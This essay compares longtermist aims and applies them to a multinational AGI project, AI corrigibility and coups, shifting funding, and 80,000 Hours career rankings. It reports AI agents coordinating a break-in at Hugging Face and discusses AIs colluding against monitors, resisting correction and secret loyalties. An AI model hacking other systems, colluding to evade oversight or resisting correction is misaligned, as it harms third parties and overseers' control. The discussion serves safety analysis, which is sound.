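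The choice of aim matters most for work on digital minds and space governance. A funder who counted only humans alive today would pay for neither, while one who wanted to improve the futures in which humanity survives might put both near the top. All six aims favour work on AI character, and also work on tools for better decision-making, as long as those tools aren't reserved for rulers. But a policy can reduce one danger and increase another, and people with different aims can then disagree about it even when they agree on its effects.

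### Should democracies build superintelligence together?

To reduce existential risk, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that a single international institution develop advanced AI and that its member states forbid anyone else to do so.

MacAskill gives a more detailed plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), based on Intelsat, an international organisation that ran communications satellites. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Germany, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, the last four of which are essential to making advanced chips. They would ban training the most advanced models outside the project. Companies would build AGI, and eventually superintelligence, under contract to the project.

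The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, so it could settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six founders. Half the data centres would be in America, but every founder could shut them down. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt the finished model and divide it among the founders, so that no country could run it alone.

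The main benefit is more time to fix safety problems. A company that stops to fix one may lose its lead to a rival, while a project without close rivals could pause for months. MacAskill would even accept getting AGI sooner, through training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than otherwise, in return for more control over when to stop and start.

The main danger of a single Western AGI project is that it would have enormous power. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes, very tentatively, that merging Western projects would probably do more harm than good. Rival companies have the expertise and motive to expose one another's misconduct, and they compete to sell good AI systems to the public. A single project would have no such rivals and would probably work closely with the American government. Rules could limit its power, but it might ignore them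 once it was strong enough.

The choice therefore depends partly on how each aim compares an AI takeover with a permanent dictatorship. Let H be the value of an ordinary surviving future, A the value after a takeover and D the value under the dictatorship. If the project lowers the chance of takeover by t and raises the chance of dictatorship by d, its net value is

t × (H − A) − d × (H − D).

The project is worthwhile if t/d is greater than (H − D)/(H − A). The table gives this threshold for each aim, using invented values.

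| Aim | How it compares the two outcomes | Points of takeover risk the project must remove per point of dictatorship risk it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid existential catastrophe, if the dictatorship isn't one | Only takeover counts | Any reduction will do |
| Avoid existential catastrophe, if the dictatorship is one | Both count equally | 1 |
| Improve surviving futures | H = 10, A = 0, D = 2 | 0.8 |
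| Reach viatopia | Both leave almost no chance of a near-best future | 1 |
| Prevent harmful lock-in | Both are permanent and equally bad | 1 |
| Keep power widely shared | Both take away almost everyone's say | 1 |
| Protect people alive today | Takeover kills half of humanity, the dictatorship a twentieth | 0.1 |
| Prevent extreme suffering | H = 10, A = 0, D = −30 | 4 |

If the project cut the chance of takeover from 10 to 8 per cent and raised the chance of permanent dictatorship from 3 to 6 per cent, it would remove about 0.67 points of takeover risk for each point of dictatorship risk it added. Someone counting deaths among people now alive would support it, as would someone who thought only takeover was an existential catastrophe. People with the other aims would oppose it, though the decision would be close for someone trying to make surviving futures better. Different values could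 reverse some of these results. For example, someone who thought misaligned AI would cause more suffering than a human dictator would favour the project much more.

People also disagree about t and d themselves. Forethought's 2024 note suggests that China might respond to a merger by speeding up its own work and trying harder to steal American models, in which case the project might not reduce takeover risk at all. The note's conclusion also depends on an estimate that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10 per cent. The note leaves room for a different conclusion if a single project could protect its models from theft and several couldn't, or if someone designed convincing safeguards against a coup.

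The project's effect also depends on what would happen without it. Sharing control with eight other democracies probably makes a dictatorship less likely than if the American government built superintelligence alone, but a single project probably makes one more likely than if several well-regulated companies built it. MacAskill tentatively considers a joint project the best feasible option, but he isn't confident that it's better than well-regulated companies, partly because of the danger of concentrated power.

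Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would happen if the first AGI project became powerful enough to govern the world. It recommends giving countries fixed shares of the vote, because otherwise a country could gain power by rapidly creating digital citizens. It also favours a temporary arrangement, which suits viatopia because people could later design a better government with AI's help. MacAskill's draft treaty would expire in 2045 or five years after AGI, whichever came first. But a project that could dominate the world might be able to ignore the deadline.

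The same note argues that including every country would add little. Going from one ruler to 100 million people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, whereas going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion multiplies it only about tenfold or somewhat more. This is weak evidence about how many moral views would be represented, since people in nine rich democracies may resemble one another more than they resemble everyone else. The note's better argument uses a survey of 24 countries, in which 64 per cent of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be good for their country, compared with only 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join the project. Someone who thinks everybody deserves a say could still object to excluding most of humanity.

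*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) starts from a different aim. It recommends a partnership of "bridge powers", partly so that its members can keep their sovereignty and gain more influence over global AI governance. If the partnership became another leading project, it would spread power more widely but might also intensify the AI race. *AI centralization and the One Ring* suggests that having several projects could remove much of the danger of a single dominant one.

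Some designs fall between one project and many. In Forethought's example, a central project would do only the safety tests and the first, most expensive stage of training. Private companies would then adapt models nearly as good as the best and compete to sell them. This would keep some of the safety benefits while limiting the project's power, though people inside it would still see the most capable systems first.

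### Obedient AI and coups

Whoever builds superintelligence must decide whom it should obey. Many safety researchers want AI to be corrigible, which means it lets people correct it, retrain it or switch it off, because training sometimes goes wrong and developers need to be able to fix the result. *Beren's Essay on Obedience and Alignment* gives the example of GPT-4o, a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users so much that it supported their delusions.

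An AI that accepts every instruction would also help someone stage a coup. MacAskill and Davidson (2026), in *The importance of AI character*, imagine a general who asks an AI to build a new regiment of machines that are loyal only to him and able to break the law. The AI follows the law itself, but nobody has forbidden it to build machines that don't, so it does as he asks. In another version, the AI recognises that he is planning a coup, refuses and reports him. People have sometimes stopped coups by refusing to take part. In 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin and the democratic opposition were sheltering, and the coup collapsed.

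*Unconditional Corrigibility is Dangerous* argues that whoever controls a powerful enough obedient AI is effectively a dictator. It proposes an AI that accepts a correction only if its original designers would have wanted it, had they known enough. But the AI would have to judge what they would have wanted, so a misaligned AI could resist a necessary correction because it wrongly decided they would have opposed it.

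Perhaps an AI could refuse to join a coup but still let people retrain it. That would stop a general who can only give orders, but not someone who controls the training and could retrain the AI until it complied. Preventing coups therefore also requires limits on who can change the AI, such as requiring several independent people to approve any retraining. This is one reason for the joint project to divide its model among the founders.

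Another proposal is to give AI some concern for society without the ambition to run it. *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* recommends habits such as pointing out serious risks, and would rank them below rules against deception and sabotage. A system with these habits has less reason to take power than one trained to maximise human flourishing, which might decide that taking power was the best way to do so. But the habits may also do less good in situations nobody foresaw.

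The same post suggests using different AI systems inside and outside the companies that build them. Systems that help design new AI would be corrigible, because they could sabotage the next generation of models. Systems that the public and governments use would be more willing to act for society's benefit. This makes sense for preventing takeover, but it gives the most obedient systems to company insiders, who could use them to build secret loyalties into later models. It would be safer if companies also recorded what people asked the internal systems to do and let outsiders check the records.

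A commenter on the post doubted that current training methods can produce such selective habits. In early tests with simulated societies, two models trained to follow instructions cooperated broadly whether the society was a democracy or an oligarchy. The tests were short and used tiny populations, so they are only weak evidence.

An AI's concern for society could also make misalignment harder to recognise. If an AI sabotaged safety research, its developers might think it was trying to seize power, but it might instead have believed that the research would help someone plan a coup. The post therefore proposes a strict ban on sabotage, whatever the motive.

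The thresholds for the joint project apply here in reverse. If letting AI refuse some orders raised the risk of takeover by one point, it would have to lower the risk of dictatorship by 1.25 points to improve surviving futures on balance, by ten points to save lives today, and by only a quarter of a point to reduce extreme suffering. If refusals alone hardly raise the risk of takeover, as seems plausible, most people could support them whichever aim they hold.

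Competition may limit a company's freedom to choose its AI's character, since customers and armies may prefer systems that do as they are told. MacAskill and Davidson reply that customers rarely see how an AI behaves in a constitutional crisis, so the market puts little pressure on that behaviour. But armies and governments may care about it much more, and they are the customers who matter most in a coup.

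### Work that most aims support

Forethought recommends protecting AI models from theft and checking them for secret loyalties, whether one project or several build AGI. Preventing theft keeps dangerous systems away from terrorists and may ease the race with China, because the leader can't lose its advantage to a thief. Checking for secret loyalties makes it harder for executives or officials to make other people's AI serve their own purposes. Neither kind of work requires agreement on what a good future looks like. Both are needed, because security against outsiders doesn't restrain insiders.

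Hutchinson adds better protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, who could reveal a dangerous model or an abuse of power. She thinks a pause in AI development would also help people prepare for many kinds of risk. But it would have less support, because seriously ill people may want AI to find a cure as soon as possible.

MacAskill also considers it very important for people to become quick and skilful at using AI advice. He told 80,000 Hours that AI could compress a century of technological progress into ten years. At that speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted little more than a day instead of thirteen. Robert Kennedy, who took part in it, thought the American government would probably have acted more aggressively if it had had much less time. Companies could start relying on AI advisers quickly, but MacAskill expects governments to be slower because of privacy rules and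 doubts about legitimacy. If so, helping legislatures and courts use AI would serve most aims and stop companies from being the only ones with good advice.

Deals with AI systems have narrower support. MacAskill told Wiblin that companies could pay a system for evidence that it is misaligned. A system that values every dollar equally and has an even chance of seizing a world economy worth $1 quadrillion would want more than $500 trillion to give up the attempt. If its chance were one in a billion, it would settle for just over $1 million. He therefore suggests training AI systems to prefer a modest certain reward to a large gamble. A commenter on *AI character is a big deal* thought deals would be relatively cheap if the system had a 1 per cent chance of taking over. On MacAskill's figures, such a deal would still cost $10 trillion unless the system disliked risk.

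Such deals could prevent a takeover and improve life for any digital minds that can benefit. But they would also let AI systems own wealth, which someone worried about gradual disempowerment might want to forbid.

### How priorities have moved

In May 2026, Hutchinson noticed that longtermists had become more concerned about extreme power concentration and less about extinction, and she looked for changes in the world that might justify the shift. The first was that alignment looks more promising than many people expected. More people also work on alignment now, so each additional person may achieve less.

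Her second reason is the speed of AI progress. If AI went from almost useless to superintelligent within days, hardly anyone would have time to plan to seize power with it. If it took many decades, governments could adapt. At the present medium-fast pace, a few people may see what is coming and make such plans before governments react. Third, she thinks the American government is in worse condition than people might have expected, because it is unusually hostile to safety laws and shows less respect for the separation of powers.

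Hutchinson also suspected that the change partly had causes that didn't justify it. OpenAI and DeepMind talked a lot about safety when they began, but events such as the turnover of OpenAI's board have made some leaders' desire for power much more obvious. A vivid danger is hard to ignore, even if it is no greater than people should have expected all along. Deeper political divisions in the United States have also made democracy feel more urgent. She worried that she was partly following the general mood without fully understanding the reasons for it.

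Others described the history differently. Tobias Häberli agreed that longtermists had shifted their focus away from extinction over the previous two years, but thought they had been unusually focused on it just before then. He remembered more talk of positive visions a decade ago. Jordan Arel suggested that people who care most about extinction may have stopped calling themselves longtermists, which could change longtermists' average view without anyone changing their mind.

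The survey that MacAskill ran at the Existential Security Summit in February 2026 gives a little more evidence. Its sixteen respondents ranked nine areas as follows, with two tied for third place:

1. AI-enabled concentration of human power
2. Misaligned power-seeking AI
3. AI's effects on knowledge, coordination and decision-making
3. Governance after AGI
5. Biological risk
6. AI character
7. The wellbeing and rights of AI systems
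8. Acausal trade, meaning cooperation between agents that can't communicate but can reason about each other's choices
9. Space governance

MacAskill warned that the survey's sample was tiny and probably self-selected. The survey also has no earlier results to compare with, so it can't show how much anyone's priorities changed. Respondents chose where to send one very capable person, who might achieve most in a neglected area even if it wasn't the most dangerous, so someone could rank power concentration first and still think misaligned AI was the greater threat.

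MacAskill cites neglect as part of the explanation. He guesses that the effective altruism and AI safety communities devote 10 to 100 times as much money and labour, adjusted for quality, to AI safety as to extreme power concentration. He therefore sees some of the recent interest in power concentration as a correction.

Funders' commitments show how fast the larger field is growing. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, reports its own in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

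| Year | Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | Over $150 million so far |

Both amounts roughly doubled from 2024 to 2025, and AI work got between five and six times as much as biosecurity in each year. These totals don't show any decline in concern about extinction among the foundation's donors and staff, nor do they separate spending on preventing takeover from spending on preventing coups. In 2025, Hadshar knew of one public grant programme on extreme power concentration, worth $4 million. The foundation's AI commitments that year were about 88 times as large, which is within MacAskill's range, though other funders may have funded either area.

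*AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a mid-2026 survey, describes funders with different priorities. Longview Philanthropy, which advises major donors, has a fund for digital minds. Macroscopic, a Swiss foundation that plans to give up to $100 million this year, concentrates on misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between advanced AI systems, priorities that suit people who want to prevent extreme suffering. Jaan Tallinn, who pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wants limits on how fast AI develops. That fund gave about $34 million in 2025, roughly 86 per cent of it to AI and 7 per cent to biosecurity, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

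Coefficient Giving also has a programme to help people alive now. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a $10–30 million call for work on how AI affects health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. The call would fund research and policy work, but not new AI tools to treat particular diseases.

Research has moved towards practical problems. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* classified notable events in the field and found that foundations and strategy fell from 67 per cent of them in 2005–2013 to 6 per cent in 2024–2026, while technical safety rose to about 60 per cent. So longtermists may be talking more about who will hold power while most researchers work on how to control AI.

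### Whether alignment still looks promising

An attack in July 2026, after Hutchinson wrote, tested her view of alignment. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Coefficient Giving reports that the agents coordinated the hack over several days, and that Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, helped conduct an independent investigation.

AI systems now understand requests well, which gave Hutchinson hope, but this understanding evidently didn't keep these agents out of another company's computers. The agents' cooperation is especially worrying because many plans for controlling AI rely on one system to report another's misconduct. The attack is little evidence of whether more capable systems would spare humanity, since it wasn't an attempt to rule the world. A single incident also doesn't show how often agents behave like this.

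The foundation's spending suggests it thinks alignment is unsolved but progress is possible. It recently approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Grants of that size support Hutchinson's point that each additional person may achieve less than before.

The Hugging Face attack is still a reason to put more weight on takeover than Hutchinson did in her first argument. It doesn't affect her concerns about the pace of AI or the American government. It may even add to her worry about power, since at least one company now has systems that can carry out a coordinated attack. An executive who learned to direct such agents reliably would have solved part of the alignment problem and become much more dangerous.

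### What explains the change

A longtermist could move from alignment to preventing coups without changing their aim. Suppose AI takeover is five times as serious a problem as coups, after accounting for how likely each is, and each doubling of money solves the same share of either problem. The value of an extra dollar is then proportional to how serious the problem is, divided by the money it already gets. If alignment gets 50 times as much money, an extra dollar would do ten times as much good against coups. If spending on preventing coups grew tenfold, an extra dollar would do equal good on either problem, and after that alignment would come first again.

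Priorities also depend on the facts, so people who want exactly the same future may disagree about what work comes first. If a new safety technique halved the danger of takeover, preventing coups would become relatively more important even if spending stayed the same. If the Hugging Face attack persuaded someone that takeover was twice as likely, they would have more reason to return to alignment work. In the discussion of *AI character is a big deal*, one participant suspected that another rejected all work except on misalignment because he thought takeover was so likely.

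Changes of aim probably explain less of the recent shift. Hutchinson recalled that Ben Garfinkel, another researcher, was already suggesting in the late 2010s that the gap between ordinary survival and a very good future might be larger than the gap between extinction and survival. This argument might change the aims of people who are new to it, but those who had known it for years would need some other reason to change. She also doubted that concern about s-risks (risks of extreme suffering) explained the move towards work on power concentration, because she thinks the strongest arguments for worrying about s-risks involve misaligned AI more than human rulers.

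Nobody has the evidence to say how much each cause contributed. A better survey would ask the same people four questions every year: how bad each outcome would be, how likely it is, how much money and labour already go to preventing it, and where they would send one more person. If the only change was in their estimates of money and labour, the funder should check those estimates again before each hire. If people now thought dictatorship much worse than before, they might still recommend the coup job after the money had evened out.

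## What the aims mean for career advice

The people who might take the funder's four jobs face the same choice, and each has only one career. Many seek advice from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that MacAskill founded with Benjamin Todd and named after the number of hours in a typical career. It ranks the world's problems by how much good an extra person could do and publishes its reasons, so readers can check how much of its advice depends on its aims.

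### How AI came to dominate the list

The founders of 80,000 Hours first focused on global poverty, in 2009. The organization explains that British and American government agencies will pay more than $1 million to save a life, while some charities in poor countries can save a child's life for about $3,000. A year of work at such a charity might therefore improve health as much as 300 years in a typical healthcare job in a rich country. The founders then looked for larger and more neglected problems, which led them to factory farming, future generations and, in 2014, pandemics.

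80,000 Hours has ranked AI first since 2016. Until 2025, its main article on AI was mostly about systems whose goals conflict with human interests. The rankings of other problems have changed. For example, *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024) moved climate change from the top group to sit alongside global health.

In April 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to concentrate on the transition to AGI. It thought AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030, and that people could influence the transition most before governments and companies had settled on laws and norms. It kept its older articles online but stopped nearly all new research on unrelated problems. It described this as "taking a bet" and said that not everyone should work on AI. Staff would judge work by how much it helps AI go well, so they could still work on biosecurity.

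Two months later, 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* moved AI-enabled power grabs near the top of the ranking, replacing an older article on stable totalitarianism. So few people worked on power grabs that 80,000 Hours thought an extra person might do more good there than on AI takeover. It also said the problem might turn out to be less pressing once more people had studied it. It listed digital minds, gradual disempowerment and s-risks as "emerging priorities", more speculative problems that could become critical as AI develops.

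The same revision removed three "meta" problems: building the effective altruism movement, improving how institutions make decisions, and research on priorities. 80,000 Hours still considered them important, but found it confusing to rank ways of solving problems against the problems themselves. Someone aiming for viatopia might have ranked better decision-making first, so removing it made the list less useful to them. Decision-making has since returned to the list in a narrower form, as AI tools for decisions.

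Small Wars Journal's *What Are the Most Pressing World Problems?* (2026) reprinted the list in January 2026, when it had nine numbered entries and power-seeking AI came first. On the version from September 2026, in 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk*, the core problems are:

1. Loss of control over AI
2. Extreme power concentration
3. Engineered pandemics
4. Great power conflict
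5. Factory farming
6. Global health
7. Climate change

The emerging priorities are now digital minds, gradual disempowerment, s-risks, AI-enhanced decision-making, space governance and catastrophic misuse of AI. Wild animal suffering, which was seventh in January, is in neither group. Work to prevent extinction or a dictatorship is at the top of the list, but much of the work to improve the futures in which humanity survives is among the emerging priorities, so 80,000 Hours has less advice for people who want to do it.

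In July 2026, 80,000 Hours announced in *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* that its board would stop posting mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. The board's manager had expected slower progress than Claude Mythos and other new models showed, and now thought it quite plausible that AI would transform the world within five years and relatively unlikely that this would go well by default. The board still posts junior jobs in those three areas, mainly because people can learn skills in them that they might later use on AI. It made no change to jobs in biosecurity or nuclear security.

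### How 80,000 Hours makes the ranking

The ranking uses scale, neglectedness and tractability. 80,000 Hours suggests imagining the ideal division of the world's resources among problems, then looking for the problems furthest from getting their share.

80,000 Hours used to give each problem a numerical score. In one version, it measured tractability by the share of a problem that doubling the resources would solve. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, the 2016 scores made AI risk over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries. But multiplying three scores also multiplies their errors. If each score had favoured AI ten times too much, those errors would have accounted for the whole advantage.

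Arden, the organisation's website director, explained on the Effective Altruism Forum that it gave up the numbers because they didn't drive the staff's views and looked more precise than they were. Instead, Arden surveyed staff and outside advisers about their own rankings, then decided what to change in the previous list. Arden did this without a vote or formula, so Arden's own views probably had an outsized influence. 80,000 Hours says it is "pretty sure" that the present order is wrong in at least some ways.

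### What the ranking assumes

80,000 Hours lists the assumptions that probably matter most. It expects AGI to transform the world, perhaps very soon and with lasting effects. It prioritizes existential and catastrophic risks, and it takes all future generations into account. It will also recommend work that may well achieve nothing, if the expected value is high enough.

Without any of these assumptions, AI would stand out less, and factory farming and global health would rank higher. If animals and digital minds didn't count either, global health might come first. But someone who cares only about humans alive today, and still expects AGI by 2030, might keep AI and biosecurity at the top, because AI and pandemics both threaten those people's lives.

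That last case depends on how much one person can achieve. Suppose a woman's work allows an effective health charity to spend an extra $300,000 a year, which saves about 100 children. To save as many lives on average by working on AI, she would have to reduce the chance of everyone dying by about one in 80 million each year. 80,000 Hours thinks fewer than 10,000 people work on reducing AI risks. If 10,000 people together reduced the chance by a tenth of a percentage point each year, each would save 800 lives a year on average. If they reduced it by a hundredth of a point, each would save 80, and she would do slightly more good by staying at the charity. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and an extra person may achieve less than the average.

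### An engineer, a lawyer and a philosopher

The table gives a job that each aim might suggest to people with three different backgrounds.

| Aim | Machine-learning engineer | Lawyer | Philosopher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid existential catastrophe | Finding out whether AI systems hide dangerous goals | Drafting laws that make companies test their models | Working out when an AI should accept correction |
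| Improve surviving futures | Building AI tools that help people reason | Designing a legal status for digital minds | Studying how people can reflect well with AI advice |
| Prevent harmful lock-in | Measuring whether chatbots entrench beliefs | Writing review clauses for treaties on space | Working out which decisions should stay reversible |
| Keep power widely shared | Checking models for secret loyalties | Protecting whistleblowers at AI companies | Asking when consent to rule by AI would be valid |
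| Protect people alive today | Building software that spots new diseases in waste water | Regulating who can buy dangerous DNA | Probably a different kind of job, such as health policy |
| Prevent extreme suffering | Training AI systems not to carry out threats | Drafting bans on cruelty to digital minds | Studying which systems can suffer |

The engineer's aim makes the least difference to what she should learn. Whether she is looking for dangerous goals, secret loyalties or a tendency to carry out threats, she has to find out what a model will do in situations where its developers haven't watched it. She could move between these jobs fairly easily, so she can choose by her talents and the available vacancies. Todd said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in May 2026 that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, had about 30 promising projects but only enough staff to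 do one or two each quarter. At that rate, finishing them would take between four and eight years.

The lawyer would lose more by switching fields, because expertise in one area of law often doesn't transfer to another. Suppose she has spent fifteen years representing whistleblowers in banking. She wants to improve the futures in which humanity survives, and she thinks the legal status of digital minds is three times as pressing as whistleblower protection. If she would be ten times as good at protecting whistleblowers as at working on digital minds, she would still do more than three times as much good by protecting whistleblowers. People who mainly want to prevent a takeover would value her work too.

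Personal fit matters more than the choice of problem when someone's advantage in one job is larger than the gap in importance between the problems. 80,000 Hours says that people may have 100 times the impact in a job that suits them better, and that work on the most pressing problems can be 100 to 1,000 times as valuable as work on familiar causes such as education in rich countries. On these figures, fit will often settle a choice between two of the most pressing problems, but it will rarely justify choosing education over AI. Both figures are rough judgements, though, and people can't know how well a job suits them until they try something like it, so 80,000 Hours recommends trying the work on a small scale before a big move.

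Being well suited to a job doesn't make it worth doing if the job has no value by someone's own standards. A philosopher who studies consciousness might be 100 times better at working out which AI systems can suffer than at anything else. If she is certain that only humans matter, she should do something else. But suppose she thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that digital minds matter, and that the problem would then be as pressing as her best alternative. Even after allowing for her doubt, her hundredfold advantage makes work on digital minds ten times as valuable as that alternative.

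Her career stage also matters. 80,000 Hours' *How to Pivot to AI Safety Without Restarting Your Career* warns that junior academics will probably weaken their academic prospects by moving towards AI, although their research and writing skills may be useful in AI policy. A tenured professor can write about AI without giving up her post, and her standing may draw more attention to her work. A junior philosopher pursuing the same aim therefore takes a much bigger risk, especially if she isn't sure she wants to leave academia.

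### How much time is left

In the interview with Qureshi, Todd described three scenarios for when AI will outperform people at most tasks: AGI arrives by 2029, progress levels off for decades, or the timing falls somewhere in between. He argued that not everyone needs to plan for the shortest scenario, because a senior government official has far more influence today than a new graduate.

Suppose the graduate could train for two years and then achieve twice as much each year. If she has T years before AGI makes her work irrelevant, starting now gives her T years of work at her current level, and training first gives her the equivalent of 2 × (T − 2). Training is better if T is more than 4. The official already has most of the experience he needs, so the same training might make him only 10 per cent more effective. He should train only if 1.1 × (T − 2) is greater than T, which requires T to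 be more than 22. If AGI is three years away, both should start work now. If it is ten years away, only the graduate should train. A movement that includes both kinds of people can therefore prepare for several scenarios at once.

This assumes that every year of work is equally valuable. In November 2026, Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours argued in *It's still up to us in 2027* that the next year matters far more than later ones. She thinks that within 12 to 18 months companies could have systems that are smarter than people in every way and that nobody can control or switch off, which would be a point of no return for humanity. She used to answer "maybe" when people in other fields asked whether to move to AI safety. She now asks them to make a plan within a week and apply for several jobs before Christmas, even if they currently save children's lives or protect animals from torture.

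Rodriguez takes an argument about delay from Claire Zabel, who leads Coefficient Giving's work on scenarios where little time remains. If someone has a year left and needs three months to change fields, they will have nine useful months, and waiting another month loses a ninth of them. If they had ten years, the same delay would lose less than 1 per cent of their useful time. Urgency therefore depends almost entirely on the forecast. Rodriguez acknowledges that forecasting is hard and that there may be more time. She adds that people can return to their old work if the world survives, but some of the children they would have saved in the meantime will have died.

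A short deadline also favours some aims over others. Zabel recommends that most people try to influence AI companies, work on policies that governments can adopt very quickly, or do safety research that produces useful results soon. A lawyer who wants to prevent a takeover could help write a state law on AI testing. One who wants fair rules for settling space could achieve little in a year, unless governments were already negotiating them. A philosopher could spend the year advising a company on its AI's character, but a doctorate on digital minds would take too long. So two people with different aims might choose the same job if they expect AGI next year, but different jobs if they expect it in twenty years.

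### Skills that serve several aims

People who are unsure which aim to pursue can learn skills that would be useful for most of them. Todd told Qureshi that 80,000 Hours had surveyed organisations it considers impactful to find out which staff they most need. Many wanted operations staff, such as managers, accountants and recruiters, and communications was another large gap. Someone who can run an office could work for an alignment group and later move to a biosecurity group.

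A specialist may achieve much more on one problem than someone with general skills. An expert in the law of armed conflict could draft limits on military AI that a good office manager could not. But if the specialist came to think that s-risks mattered most, she might have to start again. Being able to switch problems is more valuable the less certain someone is about her aim and the longer she expects to work.

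The skill also has to stay useful as AI improves. Todd expects demand to grow for skills that AI can't easily copy, such as dealing with people and making judgements in messy situations, and for skills that make AI more useful. He gives the example of radiologists, who spend only about a third of their time on the image analysis that AI does well, and whose employment has risen. This is encouraging for the next few years, but it is weak evidence about what will happen if AI learns to do the other two-thirds.

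### Arguments about the advice

In the July announcement, the board's manager admits that 80,000 Hours could be wrong to put so much weight on AI, and that jobs outside AI could be just as valuable on some reasonable views. The manager mentions the arguments for epistemic humility (holding an opinion less firmly because you may be mistaken) made by Marcus Davis, a co-founder of the research group Rethink Priorities.

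Moral uncertainty doesn't automatically favour AI jobs or health jobs. Suppose someone is 70 per cent confident in a moral view on which an AI job does ten times as much good as a health job, and 30 per cent confident in one on which it does a tenth as much. If she counts the health job as one unit of value on both views, the AI job is worth 7.03 units on average. If she counts the AI job as one unit on both, the health job is worth 3.07. Each job looks better when the other is the unit, because the two views share no common scale. If she were unsure only about a fact, such as when AGI will arrive, she could compare the jobs by lives saved and avoid the problem.

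This gives an adviser some reason to help people into several fields. Two other reasons, both given by 80,000 Hours, are that returns diminish as a field fills up and that the first people to enter a new field can find out whether others should follow. 80,000 Hours says it wants most of the people who use its advice to aim for a top problem, but doesn't want all of them to work on the top one or two.

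A related objection is that some people's best opportunities lie outside AI. The manager replied that fit usually depends on the type of job rather than the problem, since every field needs operations and communications staff. That is fair for an accountant, but much less so for someone who has spent twenty years running malaria programmes, because the board no longer lists the kind of job she would look for next. The manager accepts that any minimum standard for listing jobs will exclude some people's best options.

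When 80,000 Hours announced its new strategy in 2025, a commenter called Rocky was "deeply saddened" to lose an adviser that covered many causes. 80,000 Hours had spent thirteen years building a reputation that smaller groups couldn't quickly match. Rocky wanted it to set up a separate organisation for AI, and argued that if AGI was only five years away, the world would need its experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics to be doing their best work already. 80,000 Hours replied that it had considered a separate website and might still create one, but that it wanted its existing staff and site to reflect how urgent it thought the problem was.

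Others have asked for a more transparent ranking. In the discussion with Arden, one commenter noted that the six advisers listed on the site all had close ties to effective altruism and longtermism. Arden replied that many more people gave advice without appearing on the site, and that people who share the organisation's values are more willing to give their time. The organisation also relies on advice from Coefficient Giving, one of its biggest funders, and from Forethought, which MacAskill founded. Agreement within this group is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be, though that doesn't make the advice wrong.

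Another commenter proposed using a formal method to combine the advisers' rankings, as forecasters often do, and ranking problems separately for each goal. The commenter guessed that farmed animals would come first for improving welfare over the next few decades, pandemics for avoiding a global catastrophe in that time, and AI for avoiding extinction this century. Separate rankings would help readers more than one combined list, because readers could choose an aim and see which problems ranked highest for it. The 2016 version had a quiz that did something similar by letting users change the assumptions.

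A university teacher in the same discussion was wary of sending students who weren't longtermists to 80,000 Hours, and asked whether its staff had considered Thorstad's criticisms. Arden said they had, and thought the criticisms make it unlikely that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, but that it can still be very valuable. The teacher thought Probably Good, a newer and less well-known careers adviser, might suit those students better. 80,000 Hours recommends Probably Good to people who want to work on a wider set of problems, and its job board now links to the job boards of Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers, and to the EA Opportunity Board.

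### What readers do

There is little public evidence about whether people follow the advice. The July announcement reports that, since the change of strategy in 2025, about 88 per cent of job board users had clicked only or mostly on jobs relevant to transformative AI, 8 per cent only or mostly on other jobs, and 4 per cent on a balance of the two.

These figures count clicks, so they don't show how many people applied for a job, got one or did it well. They may also reflect which jobs the board listed rather than which jobs people preferred. If four in five of the listed jobs were about AI, someone who clicked on five at random would have a 94 per cent chance of clicking mostly on AI jobs. 80,000 Hours had already raised its standard for listing other jobs in 2025, and people who wanted those may have stopped visiting. The figures don't show people's aims either, since someone who fears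 a coup and someone who fears an AI takeover might click on the same job.

The newsletter has also narrowed its focus. All twelve posts that 80,000 Hours (2026) published between 24 September and 30 November were about AI. None of the titles mentions people using AI to seize power, which is second on 80,000 Hours' list of problems, though the posts may still discuss it.

Many people who intend to change careers probably don't. Rodriguez reports that colleagues who advise people on moving into AI safety say many of those people drop out once they see how much work it takes. To measure how much difference the advice makes, 80,000 Hours could offer it to a random half of willing applicants and compare the two halves' jobs a few years later, but the results would come too late to use if Rodriguez is right about the deadline.
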